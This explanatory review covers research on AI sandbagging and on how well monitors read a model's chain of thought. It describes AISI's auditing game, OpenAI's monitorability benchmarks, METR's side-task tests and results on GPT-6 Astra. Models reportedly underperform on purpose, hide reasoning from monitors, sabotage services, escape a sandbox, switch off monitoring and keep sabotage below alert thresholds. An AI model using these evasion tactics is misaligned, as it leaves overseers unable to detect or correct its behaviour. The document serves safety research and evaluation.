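*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models that wrote nothing incriminating. The researchers, most of them at AISI, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones, without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models.

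The red team made both sandbaggers by training copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained a password. The rules required each sandbagger to score at least 10 points higher with the password on one or more tests, which showed that it still had the ability. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on most of the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, hacking, science and tic-tac-toe. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking challenges. The harmless models could score no more than five points below the models they came from, and the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion.

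The blue team could compare each model with the small Llama, which it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
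| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. To win, it had to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% for each harmless model, so it probably exaggerated some of its numbers. But after the first phase it wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident anyone should deploy. Even its correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake. It was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning test, where it wasn't, and 75% confident about the hacking challenges, where it was.

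Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's errors looked ordinary. One question asked how many musical instruments someone had, including five trombones. Cedar counted the trombones as one item, as the small model did, and answered 8. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. The blue team found nothing suspicious in any of Cedar's transcripts.

The team found plenty to suspect in the harmless models. An AI agent it used to read transcripts accused Baobab of sandbagging, partly because the agent took a score of 49.9%, so close to half, as a sign of careful calibration. Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, which looked suspicious because the team thought it was a larger model and expected more of it. Yew was a copy of the small Llama.

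In an earlier trial with simpler models, reading transcripts had caught one of two sandbaggers with no false alarms. The red team had trained one of those sandbaggers on answers from a model told to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously deliberate. Cedar had learned from a genuinely weak model, so it made the kind of mistakes a weak model makes.

Changing the prompt didn't separate the two groups either. Many prompts raised the harmless models' scores by as much as the sandbaggers', and some of those prompts had nothing to do with the task.

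The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that the blue team trained on a model's activations to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar raised scores across many tests, a pattern no other model showed. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work on Oak. The team couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting, so it gave them little weight and missed Cedar.

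### Training the underperformance away

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained a model on a stronger Claude model's correct answer to a single test question. A model that lacks the skill should gain little from one example, but one that is holding back might improve a great deal. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it had with its password, which is how the team caught it.

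The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so some of the gain probably came from learning rather than from recovering a hidden ability. Harmless models sometimes gained too. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science questions, which kept the team wrongly suspicious of it. A gain of that size could mean a model was sandbagging or just that it learned from the example.

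Training also sometimes had to match the test. An example from the science questions raised Cedar's scores on hacking and tic-tac-toe as well, but Oak continued to underperform on hacking after training on other tasks. A more general approach had worked in Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations*, where training a sandbagging model not to refuse requests raised its score on a test of dangerous capabilities from 36.1% to 95.6% of its normal performance. The same approach didn't improve the scores of the sandbaggers that Taylor and colleagues trained. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

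They recommend that developers train models on correct examples before a test, which would remove any sandbagging without having to detect it first. This protects the test result but doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging. It also requires correct examples, which may be impossible to write for open-ended research. Developers could instead reward good attempts, but a model could prevent this by failing so consistently that there are none to reward, which is called "exploration hacking". And models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for their own reasons.

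The main limitation for reading reasoning is that the red team built the underperformance directly into the models. Under the 2024 definition, Cedar and Oak are cases of a developer sandbagging, and the models may have had no purpose of their own. They never had to work out when or how badly to fail, so there was no plan for a monitor to find. Taylor and colleagues think it is probably too pessimistic to assume that today's systems can underperform without such planning. A model that has to plan its own underperformance might still reveal the plan in its reasoning.

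### GPT-6 Astra under instruction

In September 2026, OpenAI reported on models that had to decide how to hold back. It told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, with three attempts at each. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then took the questions that a model normally got right but got wrong under the instruction, and had a monitor check only the reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

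When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor's recall was nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol but below 11% for Astra. On 50 programming tasks, recall for Astra was zero. Sol can't be compared on those tasks because it didn't underperform on them even when told to.

Some of the questions counted as sandbagged were probably ordinary mistakes, since a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging* describes earlier work that used the same way of counting. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain much of Astra's low figure, because a monitor using the same method caught nearly everything from Sol.

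When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned only that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra didn't try to hide what it was doing, and recall stayed about as high as when OpenAI said nothing about monitoring. In this test, Astra hid its underperformance only when told to hide it.

The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, a general monitor that reads the reasoning and the actions, flagged almost none of the sandbagged questions for either model, whatever the instructions. Sol's reasoning had revealed the sandbagging to the specialised monitor, so the general monitor missed evidence that was in the record. On the programming tasks, the general monitor caught fewer than half of Astra's sandbagged runs without the instruction to evade, and 2.1% with it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

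A model could also distort tests of how well its reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and asked them to make their reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Astra could make its cheating harder to spot but not easier, while the monitor caught about the same share of Sol's cheating whatever the instruction.

None of this shows that Astra sandbags unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is only a suspicion, but Astra's reasoning can't easily settle the question, because a model with this much control over what it writes could hold back without showing any sign of it in its reasoning.

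### Results that don't fit together

Even when a model's reasoning reveals nothing, an evaluator can check whether its scores are consistent with each other. If an agent repairs difficult security flaws in its everyday work but misses simple ones in a test, something is wrong. To avoid such inconsistencies, a sandbagging model would have to fake a believable level of skill across many related tasks, often without remembering how it did on the others.

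In an invented example, a model answers 80% of 200 ordinary biology questions correctly, but only 60% of 200 equally difficult questions about dangerous biology. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still have a cause other than deliberate underperformance, such as the developer removing dangerous material from the training data. The evaluator can use the gap to decide where to look, and could then train the model on a correct example to test whether it has the ability.

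A related method looks for scores lower than guessing would produce. Psychologists use it to test whether patients are faking memory loss or other problems, and Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

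The below-chance test didn't work on the small models that Cacioli told to underperform. None of the 12 conditions produced a score significantly below chance, because the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), warns that a sophisticated model could also imitate the accuracy and answer pattern of a weaker one. The test wouldn't have flagged Astra either, since 68.9% is far above chance.

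The auditing game shows that consistency is hard to judge in practice. The red team expected Cedar's broad underperformance to look less suspicious when the blue team compared its scores across tests, and the blue team did miss it in the first phase. Harmless models can also have uneven abilities. The small Llama won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, which was surprisingly good next to a much larger Mistral model. Simply comparing the two would have made the Mistral model look like a sandbagger.

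Consistency checks should work better on a model that holds back unevenly. In the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, results in arithmetic, geography and vocabulary were almost uncorrelated, a mismatch an evaluator could look for. Nobody has shown whether Astra's results would have a similar mismatch. OpenAI could check this with the answers it already has, by comparing the questions Astra missed on purpose with those that weaker models miss. If Astra missed easy questions but answered hard ones correctly, that pattern would be suspicious even if nothing in its reasoning was.

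## December 2025 to March 2026: putting numbers on monitorability

By late 2025, several teams had measured how well monitors caught particular kinds of misbehaviour, but each used its own tasks, monitor and scoring method. So nobody could use their results to tell whether one model was easier to monitor than another, or whether a model got harder to monitor during training. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced 13 evaluations meant to make both comparisons possible. OpenAI now reports the results in its system cards.

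### Three ways to know what the model did

To score a monitor, an evaluator needs to know the right answer without relying on the reasoning the monitor reads. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to find that answer.

An intervention test changes something in the prompt and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In one test, the model diagnoses a patient from symptoms and case notes, several times without the patient's own guess and several times with it. The guess is always correct. If the model reaches the right diagnosis more often when it sees the guess, the guess must account for the increase, and the monitor has to determine whether the guess influenced the model. The design comes from the 2023 hint experiments, but many of the hints are closer to what real users write.

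A process test uses a problem with only a few known solution methods. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) from the distance it travels and its average lifetime. Physicists listed three methods, each relying on particular results from relativity. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should be able to find it in the reasoning. A model that discovered a fourth method would count as unmonitorable even if it explained every step.

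In an outcome-property test, the result shows how the agent behaved. For example, an agent gets a programming task with tests that no honest solution should be able to pass, because they require an impossibly short program. If its program passes anyway, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell from the record.

Only the outcome-property tests deal directly with harmful actions. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by researchers who had rerun some of the tests, argued that the other two types show at best how well a model communicates what affected its answer or how fully it spells out its steps. Guan and colleagues included harmless behaviour because, as models become better behaved, they may cheat too rarely in tests for anyone to measure how often a monitor catches them. They hope that scores on neutral tasks will still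 be informative about misbehaviour, and they found some correlation between the two in current models. OpenAI calls it an open question how well the neutral tests predict real failures.

### A score that counts both kinds of error

Guan and colleagues multiply a monitor's recall by the share of good runs it passes (one minus the false-positive rate). They call the product g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. The monitors in this table are invented.

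| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Good runs passed | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 90% | 95% | 0.855 |
| Quick to raise alarms | 95% | 90% | 0.855 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0 |

More familiar measures change with the proportion of bad runs, which differs from model to model. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of bad runs and passes 99% of good ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, would be 0.99 if half the runs were bad, but only 0.66 if 1% were. Its g-mean² would be 0.98 in both cases. This makes g-mean² suitable for comparing models that cheat at different rates.

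The same property makes the score less useful for judging how far to trust a clean trace, which depends on how common bad runs are and which of the two errors the monitor tends to make. The cautious and quick monitors both score 0.855, but if 100 runs out of 1,000 are bad, 1.2% of the runs that the cautious monitor passes are bad, compared with 0.6% for the quick one. The quick monitor also flags 90 good runs, while the cautious one flags 45.

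The calculation changes for the other types of test. Process tests count only recall, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used a wrong method. It may have chosen a valid theorem and then multiplied two numbers incorrectly.

A harder problem for intervention tests is that nobody can tell which individual runs the hint affected. Suppose a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the hinted runs in which the model picked that option. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for recall if it flags at least that share. In their example, the model followed the hint in 80% of runs and guessed in the rest, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the runs in which the model followed the hint and still get full marks. The test also has the weakness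 Fu and colleagues identified, that the runs the monitor flags may not be the ones the hint affected.

To measure false alarms in these tests, the researchers take the geometric mean of two rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs where the hint was present but the behaviour didn't occur. Otherwise a monitor could get a good overall rate by doing well on the easy runs without the hint. They also tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even when this is false, so it has to judge from the model's record rather than its own instructions.

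MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, shares much of this method. According to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which uses it, the benchmark compares the same kinds of monitor (CoT-only, action-only and full-context) and applies the same lower bound to the number of cases a hint caused. But the score in that study doesn't penalize false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 on it and 0 on g-mean², so high scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

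### How much the reasoning helps

Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. It did only moderately well when it saw just the agent's actions and final answer, much better when it saw only the reasoning, and generally best when it saw everything. But while monitoring real training runs, the researchers found a few cases where the extra information did harm, because text in the agent's final response fooled the monitor. That text looked as if it was meant to fool a model that scored the response.

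Averages over so many tasks can hide very poor results on some of them. OpenAI reports "very low monitorability" on one set, which uses real anecdotes from an online forum to test whether a model sides with the user about who was in the wrong. Another set tests whether agents pretend to have finished tasks that a broken tool or missing image makes impossible. Guan and colleagues found cases in this set where the reasoning gave no sign of the lie. This fits the necessity argument, because such a lie takes no planning. In the other outcome-property tests, the only misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels.

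In January 2026, METR reported a similar comparison for agents on software tasks. In a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST, each agent had a main task, such as looking up an election result, and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. METR told the monitor only about the main task, and the monitor estimated the probability that the agent had done something else. METR set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the runs with no side task. The table gives the average share of successful side tasks that the monitors caught.

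| Agent | Reasoning hidden from the monitor | Reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

METR corrected these figures in July 2026. Its opening summary still says the increase for GPT-5 was more than 50 points, but the corrected increase is 28 points. The smaller increase still makes an unflagged run substantially stronger evidence that the agent did no side task. If one run in ten contained a side task, about 5.3% of unflagged GPT-5 runs would contain one with the reasoning hidden, compared with 2.3% with it visible.

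The gain for Claude was only six points. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left out incriminating passages, but the monitors were also better at catching Claude from its actions alone. OpenAI's tests used the full reasoning of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was also fairly easy to monitor from its actions, although its reasoning was the least informative of any model tested. The benefit of reading the reasoning therefore depends on how much the agent's actions already reveal, as it did in METR's earlier MALT runs.

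METR's monitors often described a suspicious action accurately but judged it harmless. The best monitors failed mostly on runs where the agent could do nearly all of the side task in its reasoning and leave only a short answer in a file. METR questions whether it is reasonable to expect a monitor to catch those runs without access to the reasoning. In both METR's and OpenAI's tests, the hardest misbehaviour to detect was the kind that took the least visible work.

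Both organisations also found that more capable models make better monitors. METR found that more capable agents were also better at avoiding detection. When it hid the reasoning, the agent's 50% time horizon relative to the monitor's helped predict how often a side task went undetected. This is a problem for developers who want an older, trusted model to watch a newer one. OpenAI found that a monitor scored higher when it was allowed to think for longer, and that its score improved faster when it could read the agent's reasoning. Access to the reasoning may therefore partly make up for a weaker monitor.

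METR's numbers are much less certain than the table suggests. The evaluation had six main tasks and nine side tasks. METR had about 120 innocent runs for setting a threshold, so a 5% false-positive rate depends on roughly six of them. In the worst cases, the confidence intervals were about 50 points wide. METR had also done little to help the agents hide what they were doing, and they often behaved very suspiciously. An agent with more practice at concealment would probably have done better.

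### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Models that write longer reasoning are generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers, and found that monitorability scores tended to rise with the length of the chain of thought. They found monitorability "generally quite low" when the reasoning was short, and doubted that developers could reliably use future systems safely under those conditions. A trace that shows no problems is therefore weaker evidence from a model running at low effort, even if the same model is easy to monitor at high effort.

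Increasing model size may have the opposite effect, because a larger model does more computation for each token it writes and so can do more of its thinking without putting it into words. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing power in initial training for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of effort, and compared monitorability between models that performed equally well.

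A small model reasoning at length could roughly match a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make behaviour more readable by replacing the large model with the small one at higher effort. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing power this requires and the slight loss of ability compared with using that extra power on the large model. In the policy debate, the term is broader and covers everything a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable.

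This result depends on a small experiment. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend, so some of the differences between sizes may be chance. OpenAI measured ability in the same fields as the training tasks, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax higher. OpenAI also didn't count the extra time users would wait for an answer.

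### Reinforcement learning and what the average hides

Baker and colleagues had shown in March 2025 that penalizing a model's reasoning could make that reasoning uninformative. Guan and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning at the largest scale had the same effect when nobody scored the reasoning. They used saved versions from two of OpenAI's training runs, for o3 and the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, average monitorability rose early in training and then stayed mostly level, though it dropped noticeably but temporarily midway through the Codex Max run. They concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale doesn't meaningfully reduce monitorability, but stressed that they had only two examples.

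The average for o3 hides large drops on three of the simpler intervention tests. Two of these tests add a hint to multiple-choice questions. On those two, o3 wrote less as training progressed, which probably explains why the monitor detected the hint less often.

The third drop was a measurement error. That test asks questions about dangerous science. In the version with the intervention, the prompt includes a warning that the model won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge, and a wrong answer it could give. Late in o3's training, the monitor seemed to stop detecting underperformance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the model had mostly stopped underperforming. Many of its remaining wrong answers were different from the one in the prompt.

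Chance had made those ordinary mistakes look like sandbagging. Even when a warning has no effect on a model, the measured effect will be slightly positive on about half the questions, and the original method kept every question with a positive result. It then penalized the monitor for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

Keeping only questions with a large measured effect wouldn't solve this by itself, because it would also keep those where chance had exaggerated the effect most. The researchers now collect 30 runs of each question with the intervention and 30 without. They use 60% of each group to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and calculate the score from the other 40%. Fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified under this method after about 600 training steps, so the researchers would no longer report a score for that part of training.

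They also checked whether the tests would reveal a real loss of monitorability. They trained a model about the size of o4-mini with a reward for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, mainly because it wrote far less. Later in training, the score kept falling after the length had stopped shrinking, and some of the model's reasoning consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalized a second model for mentioning any of three subjects, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks and hardly changed on the other evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because those subjects seldom came up in training. A developer that accidentally trained its model not to mention one kind of misbehaviour might therefore see the damage in only one of the 13 evaluations.

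### Asking the model afterwards

When a trace is short, an evaluator can try to get more reasoning from the model with a follow-up question. After the model answered, OpenAI asked it, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way or whether it had done "something sketchy". The original reasoning stayed in the model's context, and the monitor could read the new reasoning the model wrote before replying.

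This generally raised the scores, especially for models that had been running at low effort, and asking repeatedly raised them further. Showing the monitor only the model's replies helped less, so models evidently revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. This is consistent with AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which models often failed to admit cheating when asked.

Follow-up questions add little computation, because an evaluator can ask them only about runs that already look doubtful. However, OpenAI tried only a few wordings and describes the results as preliminary. A model asked about its earlier work may also produce a new explanation instead of reporting its original one. The scoring would partly reveal this, because a monitor that treated false confessions as true would raise more false alarms.

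### When the labels are wrong

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* reported that the new model had lower average CoT monitorability than GPT-5 Thinking. Much of the decline came from two intervention tests, one on medical diagnosis and the other on whether personal details in a chatbot's memory bias its advice. OpenAI read the runs behind the lower scores and found that the monitor had correctly flagged the model for plainly discussing its use of the added information. The tests had counted the monitor's flags as false alarms because the information hadn't improved the diagnosis or visibly biased the advice. OpenAI therefore doesn't think GPT-5.4 is harder to monitor on those prompts.

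The system card also reports a smaller loss of recall on the impossible tasks, which that explanation doesn't account for. But in tests of agents taking misaligned actions, monitorability rose to nearly 100%. The lower average alone would mislead a reader about both the health questions and the agents.

The impossible tasks also have labelling problems. OpenAI sets the limit for each by taking a known solution and demanding something much shorter or faster, which assumes the known solution is close to the best possible. For the LessWrong post, researchers rebuilt these tasks and gave them to the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one, the known solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96. The model wrote a valid program of 93 characters, which the test would have labelled as cheating.

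Stricter limits caused a different problem by making it less clear what counted as cheating. When one task demanded a program of only 20 characters, the model treated the limit as a mistake, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and solved the problem honestly. The researchers lean towards calling this cheating but don't think it is clear-cut. In a set of tasks with strict time limits and an explicit instruction not to alter the tests, the agent passed in 14 of 125 runs, all with genuine solutions. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 points when the researchers counted only unjustified cheating.

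They also found that few of the intervention questions were usable. They added hints to three sets of questions and tested three DeepSeek models. On average, only 3% to 5% of the questions in the worst set showed a large enough effect to count, compared with 19% to 24% in the best set. Different questions qualified for different models, so two models scored on the same test may have answered largely different questions. This weakens the comparisons between models the tests were meant to allow.

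Other developers have nevertheless begun to use the released tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM exposes its full chain of thought. Shared tests make such comparisons easier, but the results also depend on the choice of monitor. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors and acknowledge that these might follow the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily. They also left tests out of some comparisons when a model hadn't shown enough of the relevant behaviour, so averages within their paper don't always cover the same tasks.

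How the misbehaviour arises may matter more than any of this for judging effort. METR and OpenAI both instructed their agents to misbehave, METR in its side tasks and OpenAI in its sabotage tests. As Duzan and Cooper Stickland's comparison showed, such instructions tend to turn up in the reasoning, whereas a habit learned in training comes with no instructions. High recall on prompted sabotage is therefore good evidence that a monitor can detect a written plan, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a habit.

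### Whether models can control what they write

All these scores could be too optimistic if a model can clean up its reasoning whenever it expects someone to read it. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring this ability. Each task combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or, in an example from The Decoder, avoiding the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

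Published accounts give different top scores for the 13 models tested. OpenAI reports a range of 0.1% to 15.4%, while The Decoder reports a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI gives its range only for "current" frontier models, so it probably excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old by then, though neither account confirms this. Most models scored below 10%. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

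The models failed even though they understood the instructions. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", noticed in its reasoning that it had already used it, and then used it four more times. When an instruction told models not to discuss it in their reasoning, stronger models were more likely to do so anyway, which any monitor could spot. Telling models that they were being monitored raised scores by at most four points. Automated searches for better prompts helped with the instructions used in the search, but hardly at all with new ones.

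Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Part of the effect of length may come from the scoring. A model with a 1% chance of slipping in each sentence would get through 100 sentences without a mistake about 37% of the time, but almost never through 1,000. Hiding a shortcut may not require such consistency, because a model that can't follow a rule about every word might still leave out the one sentence that would reveal the shortcut.

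OpenAI's researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at different points in its reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its score for controlling its reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten. This is encouraging because developers rely heavily on that kind of training. But the evidence comes from a small model trained on one type of problem, and the study didn't test the effect of training a model specifically to control its reasoning.

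Low controllability also offers little protection against the concealment that Baker and colleagues produced, because the reward caused it rather than an instruction. A model could learn this kind of concealment and still be unable to follow a request about its wording. OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability could decline in this way even if controllability stays low.

OpenAI describes the test as a "canary", an early warning that models are getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored little higher. The researchers didn't know why the scores were so low, so they had no firm basis for predicting that the scores would stay low. GPT-6 Astra later scored higher.

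## June to December 2026: reasoning becomes harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI found it reassuring that reasoning models could hardly control what they wrote in their chains of thought. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which had far more control over its chain of thought and could also solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Either ability can let a model take a shortcut that doesn't appear in its trace. Over the same months AISI tested models from several companies, and Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

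### Claude Mythos 5 in June

AISI had been watching for this decline since the spring. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) assessed how oversight of AI systems was likely to change, using 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. It predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless developers and governments intervened. AISI then began tracking monitorability in its tests of unreleased models.

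Mythos 5 was an early example of reasoning becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, includes AISI's findings on the model's monitorability, along with Anthropic's controllability tests and results on the evaluations by Guan and colleagues. Anthropic describes the change in the reasoning text as modest. The text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and it contains more jargon.

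The model's omissions may matter more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested or graded but didn't always write this down. It also found activations indicating that the model recognised its reckless or destructive actions as transgressions while taking them. A reader therefore can't conclude that an agent overlooked a rule just because its trace never mentions the rule.

Anthropic's Mythos models have usually had more control over their reasoning than its Opus models, but control hasn't risen with every release. With one standard prompt, Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

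### GPT-6 Astra when nobody asks it to hide

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence came from tests that used Sol as the monitor and gave Astra no instruction about monitors. Averaged over these tests, the CoT-only and full-context monitors both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, while the action-only monitor did better.

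Much of the CoT-only decline came from shorter reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra wrote less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. It remained on one test about destructive actions and on another in which a patient offers an opinion about a medical question. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them independently of that opinion.

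Wording also affected how easy the reasoning was to monitor. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning. AISI also described Mythos 5's excuses for attacking real targets as motivated reasoning.

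The better action-only results are less encouraging than they sound. Five tests showed especially large gains, but Astra was more open in only two of them, where its final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced it. In a third, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully, though OpenAI says Astra was no less inclined to hide them. The gains in the other two came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

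If monitors find Astra harder to read than Sol, some of the drop in flags for serious misbehaviour from Sol to Astra on replayed coding tasks may be misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since monitors that see an agent's actions still caught nearly everything in OpenAI's sabotage tests. However, those tests involved conspicuous acts rather than small shortcuts.

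### GPT-6 Astra under instruction

Longer traces are harder for models to control, so the fairest comparison on CoT-Control uses traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

In one example, Sol and Astra were asked to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", but told to think about anything except the question. Sol complained about the constraint and then discussed the answer anyway. Astra described sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. The question needed only recall, so the example is better evidence that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning than that it can hide its thinking. Even so, Astra's reasoning doesn't show where the answer came from.

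OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves when it is told about a monitor but not told to hide from it. Because Astra rarely attacked a decoy storage system unprompted, OpenAI instructed it to do so and measured the share of successful attacks that a CoT-only monitor caught. The monitor caught all of them when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions, the share caught fell substantially. Astra wrote much less, and in some successful attacks at the highest effort settings it wrote no reasoning. Explicitly telling Astra to hide lowered the share further.

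The message mentioned a monitor and also told Astra exactly what the monitor couldn't see. In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, learning about the monitor had not led Astra to hide anything. So there is evidence that Astra sometimes hides things without being asked, but not that it does so whenever it expects to be monitored.

| Test | Instruction to Astra | CoT-only monitor | Full-context monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
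| Attack on a decoy system | Attack; no mention of a monitor | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| Attack on a decoy system | Attack; a monitor is reading the reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
| Attack on a decoy system | Attack and hide it | Caught fewer still | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage of simulated OpenAI services | Sabotage and hide it | Astra evaded it far more often than Sol did | Evasion close to zero |
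| Escape from a sandbox | Escape and switch off a monitoring process | Astra evaded it, mostly at low effort | No successful evasion |

In the sabotage test, monitors with access to the actions did much better than the CoT-only monitor. But the near-zero evasion rate was for a monitor built for that test, which OpenAI allowed to raise many false alarms. Even that monitor missed a run in which Astra presented the sabotage as a permitted test alongside real work. The system OpenAI uses in practice has to rank its alerts, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below the priority that pages the security team. A monitor that detects the right action can therefore still fail if it relies on the agent's description of that action.

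### Evidence against hidden codes

A model with this much control might also hide useful reasoning inside harmless text, which researchers call steganography. To test for this, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol programming tasks and told them to solve a mathematics problem while doing them, hiding the numerical answer in their code. It chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so that the model couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning.

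Neither model solved the problems undetected. Sol failed some that it could normally solve. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning in its chain of thought, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning.

The experiment supports the conclusion about codes better than the conclusion about risk. The monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming task, but much of the planning for a harmful act would also be useful for a legitimate one. An agent that intended to copy files without permission could write at length about their location, their size and when the network was quiet, without mentioning why. It could do this without a code, even for an act well beyond what it can plan silently.

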